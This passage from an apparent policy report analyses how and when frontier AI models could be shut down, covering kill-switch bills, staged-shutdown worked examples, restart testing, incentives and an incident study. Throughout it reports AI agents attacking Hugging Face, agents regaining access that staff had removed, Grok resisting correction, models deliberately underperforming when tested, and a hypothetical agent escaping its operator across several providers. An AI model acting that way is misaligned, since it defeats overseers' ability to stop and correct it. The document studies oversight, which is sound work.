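These figures count failed requests and complaints, but don't measure the harm that followed. One study found that after Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked in the country in 2023, the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub did not change significantly overall, and the less experienced ones did better. *Beyond Code* (2025), which summarises the study, points out that it covered only the immediate aftermath. In 2023 programmers also mostly asked ChatGPT for advice, whereas agents now carry out whole tasks.

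A deliberate shutdown could be worse than any of these outages. During the June 2025 outage, most requests still got through, and engineers were trying to restore the service. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy firm that uses an agent to sign up new clients. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for weeks or months could be disastrous.

The damage can also outlast the shutdown. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez recounts that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A judge blocked the first suspension because officials had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed, but the government soon issued another. An order that stopped all of a developer's models because of a fault in one would be open to the same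 objection.

### Lessons from escalators, chemical plants and railways

Engineers and lawmakers have already had to deal with the harm that stopping older machines can do. An escalator, for example, has two kinds of stop. In Washington, an escalator halted for an ordinary reason would slow to a stop within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), while the red button stopped it at once. Anyone may press the button despite the risk to riders, because waiting could kill someone.

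Perez would apply this rule to physical equipment that an agent controls. In his example, an agent lets an oven overheat when the only person at home is a child who has no account and doesn't know how the system works. He would require the oven's maker to fit a clearly marked manual control that needs no password. The comparison with an escalator fails for a model that serves millions of people, because a customer sees only her own task, while a bystander can see the whole escalator. A public button for the entire model would also let one prankster cut everyone off. A customer should be able to stop her own agent, but someone with more information should decide whether to stop the model for everyone.

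A chemical plant can't stop suddenly, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. Engineers define a safe state in advance, and trained operators bring the plant to it by following written steps in order. Plants are also commonly designed to move towards that state if they lose power or a signal. In California's refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one.

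AI companies could borrow the written sequence: accept no new tasks, finish or reverse the open ones, revoke the agents' access, then stop the model. They would also have to protect the shutdown system itself. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

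However, a reactor's designers know what the reactor is for, while the developer of a general-purpose model can't know the safe state for each of its thousands of uses. Customers would have to define their own. A capable agent might also use the time an orderly wind-down gave it to look for ways around the shutdown procedure, which a chemical reaction doesn't do.

A stopped train is a danger to the one behind it. The 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a train stopped on the line to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. A driver who heard a charge go off had to stop and, if no further signal followed, treat the silence as a sign of danger.

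The people on the stopped train also need to know what is happening. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but nobody told them so. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out onto the track.

For AI, the equivalent is a quick, machine-readable warning that the model has been withdrawn and that customers' software should stop sending requests and use its fallback. But a railway controller knows which trains are on the line, while nobody has a comparable record of who depends on a model. A following train also only has to wait, whereas customers' software may repeat a failed request thousands of times, or switch to a competitor's service and overload it.

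### Shutting down one model in stages

In this invented example, a widely used model answers 1,000,000 requests an hour, 50,000 of them from critical customers such as hospitals, banks and water companies. The developer learns that criminals are sending the model about 50 requests an hour to write working attacks on a common industrial controller. The developer has a filter that catches 90% of these requests, and its critical customers need six hours to move elsewhere.

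| Time | Step | Requests answered per hour | Dangerous requests that get through per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | None | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| 0:00 | Restrict the dangerous capability with the filter, and warn customers | About 1,000,000 | 5 |
| 1:00 | Slow new requests by halving the traffic from non-critical customers | 525,000 | 2.5 |
| 2:00 | Move critical customers, in groups, to an earlier version or another supplier | 525,000, falling to 475,000 | 2.5 |
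| 6:00 | Suspend the service, keeping the model loaded so that it could resume in minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 7:00 | Shut down: unload the model, revoke its agents' credentials and block automatic restarts | 0 | 0 |

The developer could end the sequence early if the filter proved good enough. Several of the steps resemble the milder measures that H.R. 9917 would have officials consider.

The developer slows service before moving customers because this frees servers to run the earlier version. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the dangerous ability. Otherwise, critical customers have to go to another supplier, which may have little spare capacity. A supplier that handled 600,000 requests an hour with a tenth to spare could take the 50,000 critical requests but far less than the full million. The parties would therefore need to agree beforehand on which customers count as critical, including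 hospitals that use the model through another company's software.

About 18 dangerous requests would get through during the six hours. An immediate shutdown would stop all of them, but critical customers could lose up to 300,000 requests while they moved. Leaving other customers aside, a gradual shutdown is better only if one dangerous answer does less harm than about 17,000 interrupted critical requests. That might be true of an attack that exposes some passwords, but probably not of one that poisons a city's water.

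Going slowly is also much riskier if the model's own agents are the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged 320 actions an hour on their first day. At that rate, they could take about 1,900 more during a six-hour wind-down, and a warning to customers might reach the agents too. Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a serious enough incident may justify a broader and more disruptive stop. If irreversible harm is likely before the last step would take effect, the developer should skip the earlier steps. It may still be able to cut off the dangerous agents immediately and move everyone else in stages.

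An emergency order can still let activity already under way finish safely. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, the order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air land. An order to shut down an AI system could similarly allow a few minutes to finish specified tasks, such as a transfer of medical records, provided they were unrelated to the danger.

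### Securing the system and the evidence

A stopped system may start again if nobody secures it. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain pressure. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, and the air slowly leaked from the brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

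In a data centre, software that restarts failed jobs poses a similar danger, as does a technician who doesn't know about the order and repairs what looks like an ordinary fault. Staff should disable automatic restarts, cancel scheduled tasks and tell every shift who is authorised to lift the order.

They also need to keep enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct and repeat what happened:

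- the exact weights, with the settings, standing instructions and safety filters in use at the time
- the harness, including any notes or memories the agents had built up
- timed logs of requests, actions and credentials, and of messages between agents
- the working memory of the affected machines, if staff can copy it before cutting the power

The harness and instructions should be saved along with the weights, because changing them may change how the model behaves. With only the logs, people could see what the model did but couldn't test whether it would do it again. Perez would keep essential records, such as monitoring logs, where an agent can't reach them.

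Preserving all this also creates risks. The weights of a model that was too dangerous to run would be dangerous if stolen, so the developer should encrypt them, store them offline and require two people to unlock them. The logs may contain patients' records or trade secrets, and investigators should see only as much of these as they need.

### What to show before restarting

The 737 MAX offers a model for restarting. The ban on flying it had no end date, and the regulator lifted the ban after 20 months, once it had specified the corrections that each aircraft needed "before further flight". These involved new software and pilot training. In 2013 the same regulator had let the Boeing 787 return after operators modified its batteries. It did not require the accident investigation to be complete in either case.

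AI companies shouldn't have to explain everything about a model, but they should understand a fault's cause well enough to reproduce it on a preserved copy. If they can't reproduce the fault, they can't tell whether they have fixed it.

They then have to test the fix many times, because models don't always respond to the same request in the same way. Suppose the fault appeared in one run out of 1,000. A company would learn almost nothing from 100 clean runs of the repaired model, since the unrepaired model would also get through 100 runs without a fault about 90% of the time. The unrepaired model would get through 3,000 runs only about 5% of the time, so 3,000 clean runs would be fairly good evidence that the fix worked. This assumes the tests resemble real use. Perez notes that models in experiments often suspect they are being tested and can deliberately perform badly. Repeating real tasks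 from the preserved logs would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Outside reviewers should see the failed tests as well as the successful ones, and be able to refuse a restart. Preferably, they should not be the people who originally approved the model. Perez traces the 737 MAX's problems partly to its certification, and a reviewer who missed a fault has a reason to play it down later.

Service should return gradually, because a sudden return can cause a second failure. On 29 May 2026 Microsoft's service for running OpenAI models began to recover from an outage, then failed again two hours later. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) attributes the second failure to a surge of repeated requests, which engineers had to divert to separate servers. Less than two months later, OpenAI had a second wave of errors after an initial recovery, when its infrastructure provider's automatic defences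 against flooding attacks blocked traffic (OpenAI, 2026). A developer should therefore readmit customers in groups, as Anthropic did for other reasons in June, and tell customers' software how long to wait before trying again. Customers need to check unfinished tasks before resuming them, or an agent may pay the same bill twice.

Each stage has to last long enough to reveal a problem. If the model in the earlier example returned to 1% of its traffic, it would answer 10,000 requests an hour. A fault that occurred once in a million requests would then appear about once every 100 hours, so a one-day trial would probably miss it.

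Emergency tools make a restart faster. The June 2025 outage at OpenAI lasted longer because the company had no tool for quickly reconnecting its servers. OpenAI later promised to hold regular recovery drills.

### What customers can prepare

A customer's inventory of its agents should also cover every important process that relies on an AI model, as Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security recommends in ITPro. Given Cursor's failure in September, customers should probably also ask their software suppliers which models they rely on. Guccione expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few frontier models.

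A second supplier is useful if the customer has tested its own tasks on that supplier's model, since the same instructions may produce different results there. Mondaq also suggests using older models where they are good enough, because governments are more likely to target the newest. The June order, for example, left Anthropic's older models available. Off-site backups would protect a customer's data, and some insurance policies may cover lost business. Contracts could include a remedy for a suspension, although only large customers are likely to get such a term.

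None of this helps if every supplier is down or an order covers all of them, so essential services also need a fallback that doesn't use AI. Perez would make this a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities. They would only have to maintain the capacity for a defined minimum, such as assessing urgent patients, authorising payments or keeping water flowing.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to sort 1,200 patient messages a day, and its staff could sort only 300 by hand. If a simple form asking about chest pain and breathing trouble identified the 150 most urgent messages, staff could deal with those and postpone the rest. The hospital would have to practise this with the model switched off, because staff who never sort messages will get slower at it.

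Businesses can also limit what an agent can do irreversibly before anyone stops it. Perez suggests holding some transfers before they settle and keeping deleted files recoverable. Such delays have drawbacks, so he would use them only for actions that could do serious harm, and make exceptions where waiting would itself be dangerous.

A survey by Kiteworks, which sells security software, found that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals worked in organisations without a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, according to ITPro. The question didn't cover working without agents, but an organisation that has never tried to stop its agents has probably not practised working without them either. Perez found that neither US emergency-planning rules for hospitals, banks and power companies nor the AI laws he examined require such practice.

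## Why companies resist, and which terms would answer them

A developer that stops a model loses sales, and some of the customers who leave may not come back, so developers have a reason to oppose shutdown laws. But their public statements are mixed, and some of the sharpest criticism of the 2026 bills has come from think tanks and commentators.

### Who has opposed a switch, and who has asked for one

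The first big fight was over SB 1047, the California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported "fierce opposition" from many big technology companies, start-ups and venture capitalists, who called the bill an overreach. But the bill would also have exposed companies to lawsuits and required them to take reasonable care against catastrophe, so an investor could oppose it without objecting to the shutdown clause.

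OpenAI (2024) didn't mention that clause in its letter against the bill. It argued that dangers such as biological weapons are a matter for federal agencies, and that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although OpenAI objected to having California's attorney general and a new state board enforce the bill, it didn't challenge anything the bill would have required of companies.

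Nvidia's August 2025 post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia said again that December that its chips have none. The post compares a switch in a chip to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

No trade association seems to have published a letter on the AI Kill Switch Act. The closest document is NetChoice's *Comments for the Record on the Federal Trade Commission Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), which is about the accuracy of AI answers. NetChoice, which represents internet companies, asked for legal protection for "good-faith safety guardrails" and for rules that distinguish a model's developer from the business that deploys it.

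Anthropic has asked for more government power. On 10 June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that frontier models should be tested, as aircraft are, and that their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they fail (quoted in Turan (2026), *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block* adds that third parties would do the testing. Two days after the essay, the government reversed one of Anthropic's own releases, though not under the kind of law Amodei had in mind. His 30 November outline for legislation again gives the government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The outline also suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

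In a BBC interview, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, asked whether the law should require kill switches and whether a third party should be able to verify that they work (Constantin, *Anthropic’s Jack Clark*, 2026). He said society "might want to eventually pass rules around" this, which supports having the debate more than it supports any bill. He also said that Anthropic can already shut its systems down. Two days earlier, Ted Lieu had asked Amodei for something stronger, a certificate that he can turn off his models and agents "now and in the future" (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026).

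Anthropic may want the government's shutdown power to be narrow. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, reported in October that the company was lobbying for one limited to models poised to kill more than 50 people. AP noted in December that it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

### Two reasons not to stop

Michael Vermeer of RAND told USA Today that companies are very unlikely to use a kill switch if they aren't liable for the damage caused by not using it. This problem is separate from the fear of losing customers to a rival, and it needs its own remedy.

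An invented example separates the two. Two companies sell similar models, and both models develop the same dangerous fault. Each company can keep running or stop for repairs. Leaving aside the harm that the fault does, their profits in millions of dollars would be:

- 100 each if both keep running
- 80 each if both stop, because most customers wait
- 40 for a company that stops alone and 130 for the one that keeps running, because customers switch

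Each faulty model that keeps running also causes $65 million in harm. The table shows one company's profit after it pays for its share of that harm.

| Harm the company pays for | Both run | Both stop | It stops alone | It runs alone | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 80 | 40 | 125 | Keep running, and oppose a rule that stops both |
| 30 | 70 | 80 | 40 | 100 | Keep running, but support a rule that stops both |
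| 65 | 35 | 80 | 40 | 65 | Stop, whatever its rival does |

When a company pays for 30, it would rather both it and its rival stop than both run. But it earns more by running, whatever its rival does: 100 instead of 80 if the rival stops, and 70 instead of 40 if the rival runs. The rival faces the same choice, so both keep running. A rule that stopped both at once would leave each 10 better off. Anthropic gave much the same reason for abandoning its promise to pause alone.

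When each company pays for only 5, both prefer running, and this is a bigger obstacle than competition. A rule that stopped them would leave each 15 worse off, so they would have reason to lobby against it together. The rule would still be worth having, because it would spare outsiders 60 for each company stopped. The remedy in this case has to be liability or a legal duty to stop.

With these numbers, a company favours a common rule once it bears more than 20 of the harm, and it stops even without one once it bears more than 60. Liability can therefore lead companies to support a common rule even when it is too weak to make any of them stop alone. The Tribune reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has asked for both civil liability and criminal penalties. But a company can't pay for a disaster bigger than its assets, and victims may be unable to prove which model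 harmed them. In those cases the law has to directly require companies to stop.

### Is $20 million a day enough?

A fine also makes it more expensive to keep a system running. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million for each day a company disobeyed an emergency order. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, from August 2026, put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. That figure is unaudited, comes from one unnamed source and projects recent sales over a full year. It works out to about $178 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 11% of the company's daily revenue.

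If half of the revenue goes on running the models (an assumed share), defying an order would be cheaper than obeying it, even after paying the fine, when the models covered by the order bring in more than $40 million a day, or about 22% of sales. A flagship model might well bring in that much. A court could still order the company to comply, and few companies would openly defy a court. But the text in the U.S. House of Representatives contains no criminal penalties, whereas the June letter to Anthropic threatened them.

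The same fine would be crushing for the smallest company the bill covers. Such a company has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would treat companies more evenly. The European Union's maximum of 3% of yearly revenue would come to $1.95 billion for a company with revenue of $65 billion. The American fine would take 98 days to reach that amount.

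### Lost sales and rivals that keep running

Fable was unavailable for about 18 days in June. If Anthropic had to withdraw everything it sells for that long, it would lose about $3.2 billion in sales at the August rate, not counting later sales lost because customers had rebuilt their software around another model and stayed with it. A company would understandably not want someone else to have the power to force such a withdrawal.

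The risk looks smaller when spread over time. If such a stop had a one-in-ten chance of happening each year, which is a high guess, the expected loss would be about $320 million a year, or 0.5% of sales. Most stops would also be much narrower, such as closing one account or disabling one ability. But a small company with one product and little cash might not survive a single long stop.

The objection about foreign competition is harder to answer. "American law does not govern Chinese systems or global systems," Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He says years of American approvals and paperwork let China take over the commercial drone market. 444's *Kötelezővé tehetnék az AI-rendszerek vészleállítóját az Anthropic társalapítója szerint* (2026) reports that President Trump has written that whoever wins the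 AI race wins, and that only China is pleased by what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centres. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the bill could make foreign models more attractive.

The drone comparison is weak because drone approvals kept products off the market, while a kill switch leaves a product on sale until something goes wrong. The bill also doesn't exempt foreign companies. A Chinese developer that met the cost and revenue tests would have the same duties, although DHS would struggle to enforce them against a company with no staff or servers in the United States. An American company could still lose customers in Brazil or India to a competitor beyond the reach of American orders. Only an international agreement would solve that problem, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed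 signals* (2026) calls global governance of this kind, including kill switches, a "non-starter" without the United States and its companies. It describes unpredictable American policy as one of the barriers.

When one developer has an accident, a rule that binds every developer should stop only those whose models have the same fault. In the invented example, both models had it. If only one does, the other company should keep running its model, and losing customers to that company is a fair consequence for the developer of the faulty one. All developers should have a duty to keep a switch, to check promptly whether their models have a fault found elsewhere, and to stop them if they do. Putting this duty in law would also help because competitors that privately agree to withdraw their products may break competition law.

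Some foreign customers may leave simply because a switch exists. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* raises the question of "what foreign government will want to run American AI agents" under such a law. Foreign customers had grounds for worry in June, when Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, lobbied Washington for an exemption and an unnamed source put his chances at zero (City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). A British start-up group titled its commentary *Trump’s Anthropic Kill Switch is the AI Wake Up Call Britain Needs*.

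But all of this happened without a kill-switch law. Anyone who rents a model from an American company already depends on what the US government allows that company to do. A law that limited when officials could intervene might reassure foreign customers. The present bill would do little for them, though, because only the company that receives an order can appeal it.

### Lawsuits from customers

Suppose a developer sees signs that its model may be helping someone attack a water company. A cautious lawyer might advise the developer to wait before stopping the model. Stopping it over a false alarm would break the developer's promises to customers, and some of them may sue. If the alarm is real and the developer waits, the victims may never prove that the model was involved.

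A government order reduces this risk, because contracts like Anthropic's allow for such orders. A voluntary stop is faster, but the company may not have that defence. The AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't provide it, because under the bill a company's good faith affects only the size of a fine.

Congress could protect a company from customers' claims for losses caused by a stop made in good faith. It would need to attach conditions, or a company could relabel an ordinary breakdown as a safety measure. A reasonable set might require the company to:

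1. record what evidence it had when it stopped the model
2. stop no more than seemed necessary
3. warn critical customers, if there was time
4. report the stop to a public authority within a day
5. refund customers for service they didn't receive

The protection shouldn't cover harm the model did before the stop, or harm from an unreasonable delay in stopping it, because liability for that harm gives a company a reason to act. Companies and customers can also set terms by contract without waiting for Congress. TechTarget suggests that businesses negotiating with suppliers consider the means of intervening in an AI system. The same contract could settle who pays for a false alarm.

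### A switch in the wrong hands

Nvidia calls a kill switch in its chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Its GPUs are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-control systems as well as AI data centres, so whoever seized a switch shared by all of them could do enormous damage. Nvidia and CyberScoop cite the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the following year.

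The Clipper Chip precedent fits some kill switches better than others. CyberScoop concedes that the chip endangered the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch endangers the availability of a service. Someone who stole a kill switch could turn a model off but couldn't use it to read anyone's data. Availability matters a great deal once banks and power grids depend on AI. But every developer that hosts a model already has staff who can take it offline, so attackers can already target that ability. The bill wouldn't add a government connection to the developer's servers. It would add danger only if companies built new remote controls to comply and protected them badly.

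With chips the objection is much stronger, because one stolen key could disable machines belonging to thousands of owners. In its post, Nvidia criticises controls that work "without user knowledge and consent", but that criticism doesn't apply to a chip that openly needs a licence to run. Designers could also exempt scanners and radar by requiring licences only for data-centre chips. But they can't eliminate the danger of a stolen or lost key, and Nvidia has good reason to object until someone has tested a working prototype against serious attackers.

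### Orders given for the wrong reasons

Governments may misuse a power to switch off information systems. Thierer calls it "extraordinarily dangerous" and sees a conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. According to Reason, Congress considered an "internet kill switch" for emergencies in 2010 and dropped it partly for that reason. CyberScoop also says the bill gives CISA too much discretion to decide what counts as a frontier AI risk.

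Recent events support the worry. In June officials gave little public evidence for their order against a company they were already quarrelling with. Pressure can also come from the other party. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wrote in September that if OpenAI couldn't guarantee the safety of GPT-6 Astra, "it should be removed from public use NOW". No developer can guarantee a model's safety, so a rule requiring such a guarantee would let officials remove any model they chose.

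The best reply is that the government already has this power, as the June order showed, and a statute could limit it by requiring evidence and giving the company a quick hearing before a judge. These protections would help much less if officials could bypass them by sending an export-control letter, and the AI Kill Switch Act has no clause against this. A better law would make its own procedure the only one the government could use to stop a model in an emergency.

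Compensation would further discourage careless orders. But if the government had to pay whenever a feared disaster didn't happen, officials would hesitate even when the evidence was good, because the government would owe money even for a stop that prevented the disaster. It should pay only if the order was unreasonable on the evidence available at the time, or went further than that evidence justified. Even so, compensation for an 18-day stop could run to billions of dollars. Congress might cap the payments, which would leave the largest developers with some uncompensated losses.

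### Developers who publish their weights

A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A law requiring every developer to be able to stop every copy would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model it covered. Such a ban would be a loss. Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight model to investigate the July break-in after commercial models had refused to help. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

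The answer is to limit each company's duty to copies it controls, as SB 1047 did. The developer would be responsible for its own service, and a cloud company for the copies it hosts. The bill's revenue threshold would also spare most small developers. But this protects publishers of open-weight models by leaving no one responsible for shutting down copies that nobody can find. If such copies of a model would be dangerous, the decision about whether to release it has to come before its developer publishes the weights. Testing before release would be a heavier burden than maintaining a kill switch, and open-weight developers could fairly object that it falls mainly on them.

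### Whether any switch would work

Axios writes that "there's no single plug to pull" because the strongest systems run across many computers. Thierer thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use the bill to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and then stop "competing on safety". The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes an AI that changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its controllers, but dismisses such scenarios as science fiction.

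That last dismissal is too hasty, because the agents in OpenAI's July test did regain access that staff had removed. Thierer is probably right about speed, since DHS would first have to learn of an incident and then consult two other agencies. But the switch would still be useful to the company that holds it, because stopping hosted models and known agents would cover many incidents, even if the switch failed against a system that had spread to unknown machines.

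Regular drills could address his worry about a legal minimum. Without them, a company can satisfy a rule on paper with a switch that has never worked, and officials would find out during a disaster. Drills would expose such a switch, especially with outsiders present, as Clark's question about third-party verification implies. It takes many drills to be confident, because a switch that fails one time in four would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. Narrow drills, such as cutting off a group of test agents, can be frequent because they disturb nobody. Companies should also practise withdrawing a whole model, perhaps once a year, at night when few people are using it.

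### Terms that companies could accept

Few of these terms are in the AI Kill Switch Act, which its sponsors could still amend or reintroduce in the new Congress.

| Objection | Term that would meet it | What the bill has | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sales | Narrow triggers, and the mildest step that would work | Orders must be proportionate, but three of the four triggers have no minimum severity | A long stop could ruin a small company |
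| Rivals keep running | The same duties for all large developers from the same date | Common duties, but no duty to check for a fault found elsewhere | Competitors abroad |
| Customers sue | Protection for a good-faith stop | Nothing | Customers bear some losses themselves |
| Someone seizes the switch | Split authority, and a separate switch for each company | The company operates its own switch | Stolen keys, above all for chips |
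| Political orders | A court ruling within days, automatic expiry and compensation | A court can review an order, with no deadline | Pressure on companies outside the legal procedure |
| Open weights | Duties limited to copies a company controls | Unclear | Downloaded copies |
| No switch works | Regular drills before outside witnesses | A check after each order, but no drills | Systems that resist or have spread |

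The trigger would probably be the hardest term to negotiate. The bill's threshold for deaths is 10, and they must already have happened. The proposal that Wilkins attributes to Anthropic would require more than 50, but the model would only have to be "poised" to cause them. Officials could therefore act earlier, which matters more than a lower threshold when a disaster unfolds in hours.

"Poised" would need a definition. Suppose tests suggest a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill 10,000 people. That averages out to 100 deaths, but the most likely number is zero, so a company could argue that the model isn't poised to kill anyone. The text should therefore state a minimum probability as well as a number of deaths. A trigger based only on deaths would not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, in which nobody died. A workable list would add serious damage to critical services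 and an agent's escape from its operator's control.

Fast review is easier to agree on because it suits companies and officials with a good case. A judge could hear the government's evidence privately within three days, and the order could lapse after a week unless the judge extended it. The company would stay offline during the review, but a mistaken order would cost it days of sales instead of the weeks that Anthropic lost.

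### Who should hold the switch

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. Senator Kennedy's bill would leave the developer to decide whether to stop its system.

The case for letting the company control the kill switch is that, as Vermeer points out, anyone who uses one probably wants to act quickly and be fairly sure of the need, and both are harder for government staff than for the people operating the model. But the company has a conflict of interest, because it loses sales if it shuts the model down, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on others. Giving a regulator direct control would remove that conflict. It would also create the remote access that security specialists fear, and leave the decision to people who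 may know little about the model or may answer to a politician with a grudge.

Operating the switch and deciding when to use it can be separate jobs. The company should operate the switch and be legally required to use it when a trigger occurs. Its on-call staff should be able to stop a single agent or test without asking anyone, because stopping one by mistake does little harm. A regulator should be able to order a stop that the company has refused, subject to quick review by a judge. If the company defied the order or had lost control of its machines, the regulator could turn to the data centre to carry out the stop, although the present bill doesn't allow this.

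For the most disruptive switches, such as a licence that thousands of chips depend on, no single holder is safe enough. Suppose there are three possible holders, each with a 1% chance per year of misusing its key or having it stolen, and each unreachable in 5% of emergencies. If these failures are independent, the results depend on how many keys a stop requires.

| Keys needed for a stop | Chance per year of a wrongful stop | Chance that a needed stop fails |
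|---|---|---|
| One holder with the only key | 1% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.01% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring any two of three key holders to agree is better than relying on a single holder on both counts. The numbers are invented, and real failures are rarely independent. The same stolen software might expose all three keys, and a president could pressure two federal agencies at once. The holders should therefore be as different as possible, for instance the company, a regulator and a body that neither of them appoints. Two of them could still agree on a bad decision, or agree too late. This arrangement would usually be too slow for a developer's own service, so the company's staff should be free to stop the service first and explain afterwards.

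## What could be done in an emergency with today's means

No group of independent key holders exists yet for AI systems. In an emergency today, people would have to use the controls companies already have and whatever legal powers officials could find. Past incidents suggest that often nobody would stop the system.

### How often people stop a harmful system

Perez drew his incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He used 80 of its 1,480 entries to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 (80%) of the remaining 1,213, nothing interrupted the system while it was doing harm.

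The models also recorded whether anyone could have stopped the system and, if not, whether the technology to do so didn't exist or existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it. The "available but unused" figures for each kind of system follow from Perez's other numbers by subtraction.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
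|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools that only return an output | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Agents | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 241 | 340 | 506 | 126 |

In 47 cases, an agent carried on although somebody could have stopped it. Perez emphasises that agents mostly lacked the technology for a stop, but that is true only of 35 other cases. The 47 cases are mildly encouraging, because people can learn to use an existing stop faster than engineers can invent one. However, Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agents, so these cases are only partly about software.

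Automatic cutoffs inside the system caused only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the other 34. Some stops were quick. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it began producing racist messages.

The classification is unreliable in places. The two models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Their agreement on feasibility scored 0.32 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Perez settled the disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

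Some results depend on his definitions. He treated deepfakes and similar content as a gap in the law, although he accepts that software can't reliably screen them out beforehand. This inflates the "legal authority missing" column if the real problem is the technology. He found no incident in which a stop was impossible, but he counted a stop as possible even if someone would first have had to invent a way to do it. The database is also less likely to include stops that quietly prevented harm, so the true share of unstopped systems may be below 80%.

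Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the other was xAI's chatbot Grok, which in 2025 resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it. The data end in May 2026, before the June shutdown and the July break-in, so they can't show how people would handle the hardest emergencies. Three invented cases, ordered from easiest to hardest, give a better idea.

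### A hosted model at a cooperative developer

A water company notices that an agent is trying to get into its pump controls. The agent runs on the servers of a single developer, which wants to help.

The water company should disconnect the pumps from the internet and call the developer's security staff. The staff can end the agent's session or suspend the account under the developer's terms of service, probably within minutes of finding it. If they can't tell which account is responsible, they may have to withdraw the model, which took Anthropic less than five hours in June.

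Finding the right account could take longer than closing it. In July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to act on an alert about its own test runs. Its new rule allows about an hour.

The government would add little if the developer cooperated. If the developer refused, officials could try another export-control letter. The one in June took about a day from the first phone call and rested on disputed law. The president's executive order on AI security, also from June, wouldn't help because, as Perez notes, it doesn't identify anyone who may order a halt. Its firmest provision directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but prosecution comes after the damage.

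Commands the agent had already sent to the pumps would still take effect. Other versions of the model might also keep running unnoticed inside the company, as one did at OpenAI in July.

### An agent spread over several providers

Now suppose the agent has escaped from its operator. Copies of its harness run on servers at three hosting companies, one of them abroad. They use stolen keys to call models from two developers, and leave messages for one another on a file-sharing service. The times in the table are guesses.

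| Whom to call | What they could do | Under what authority | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
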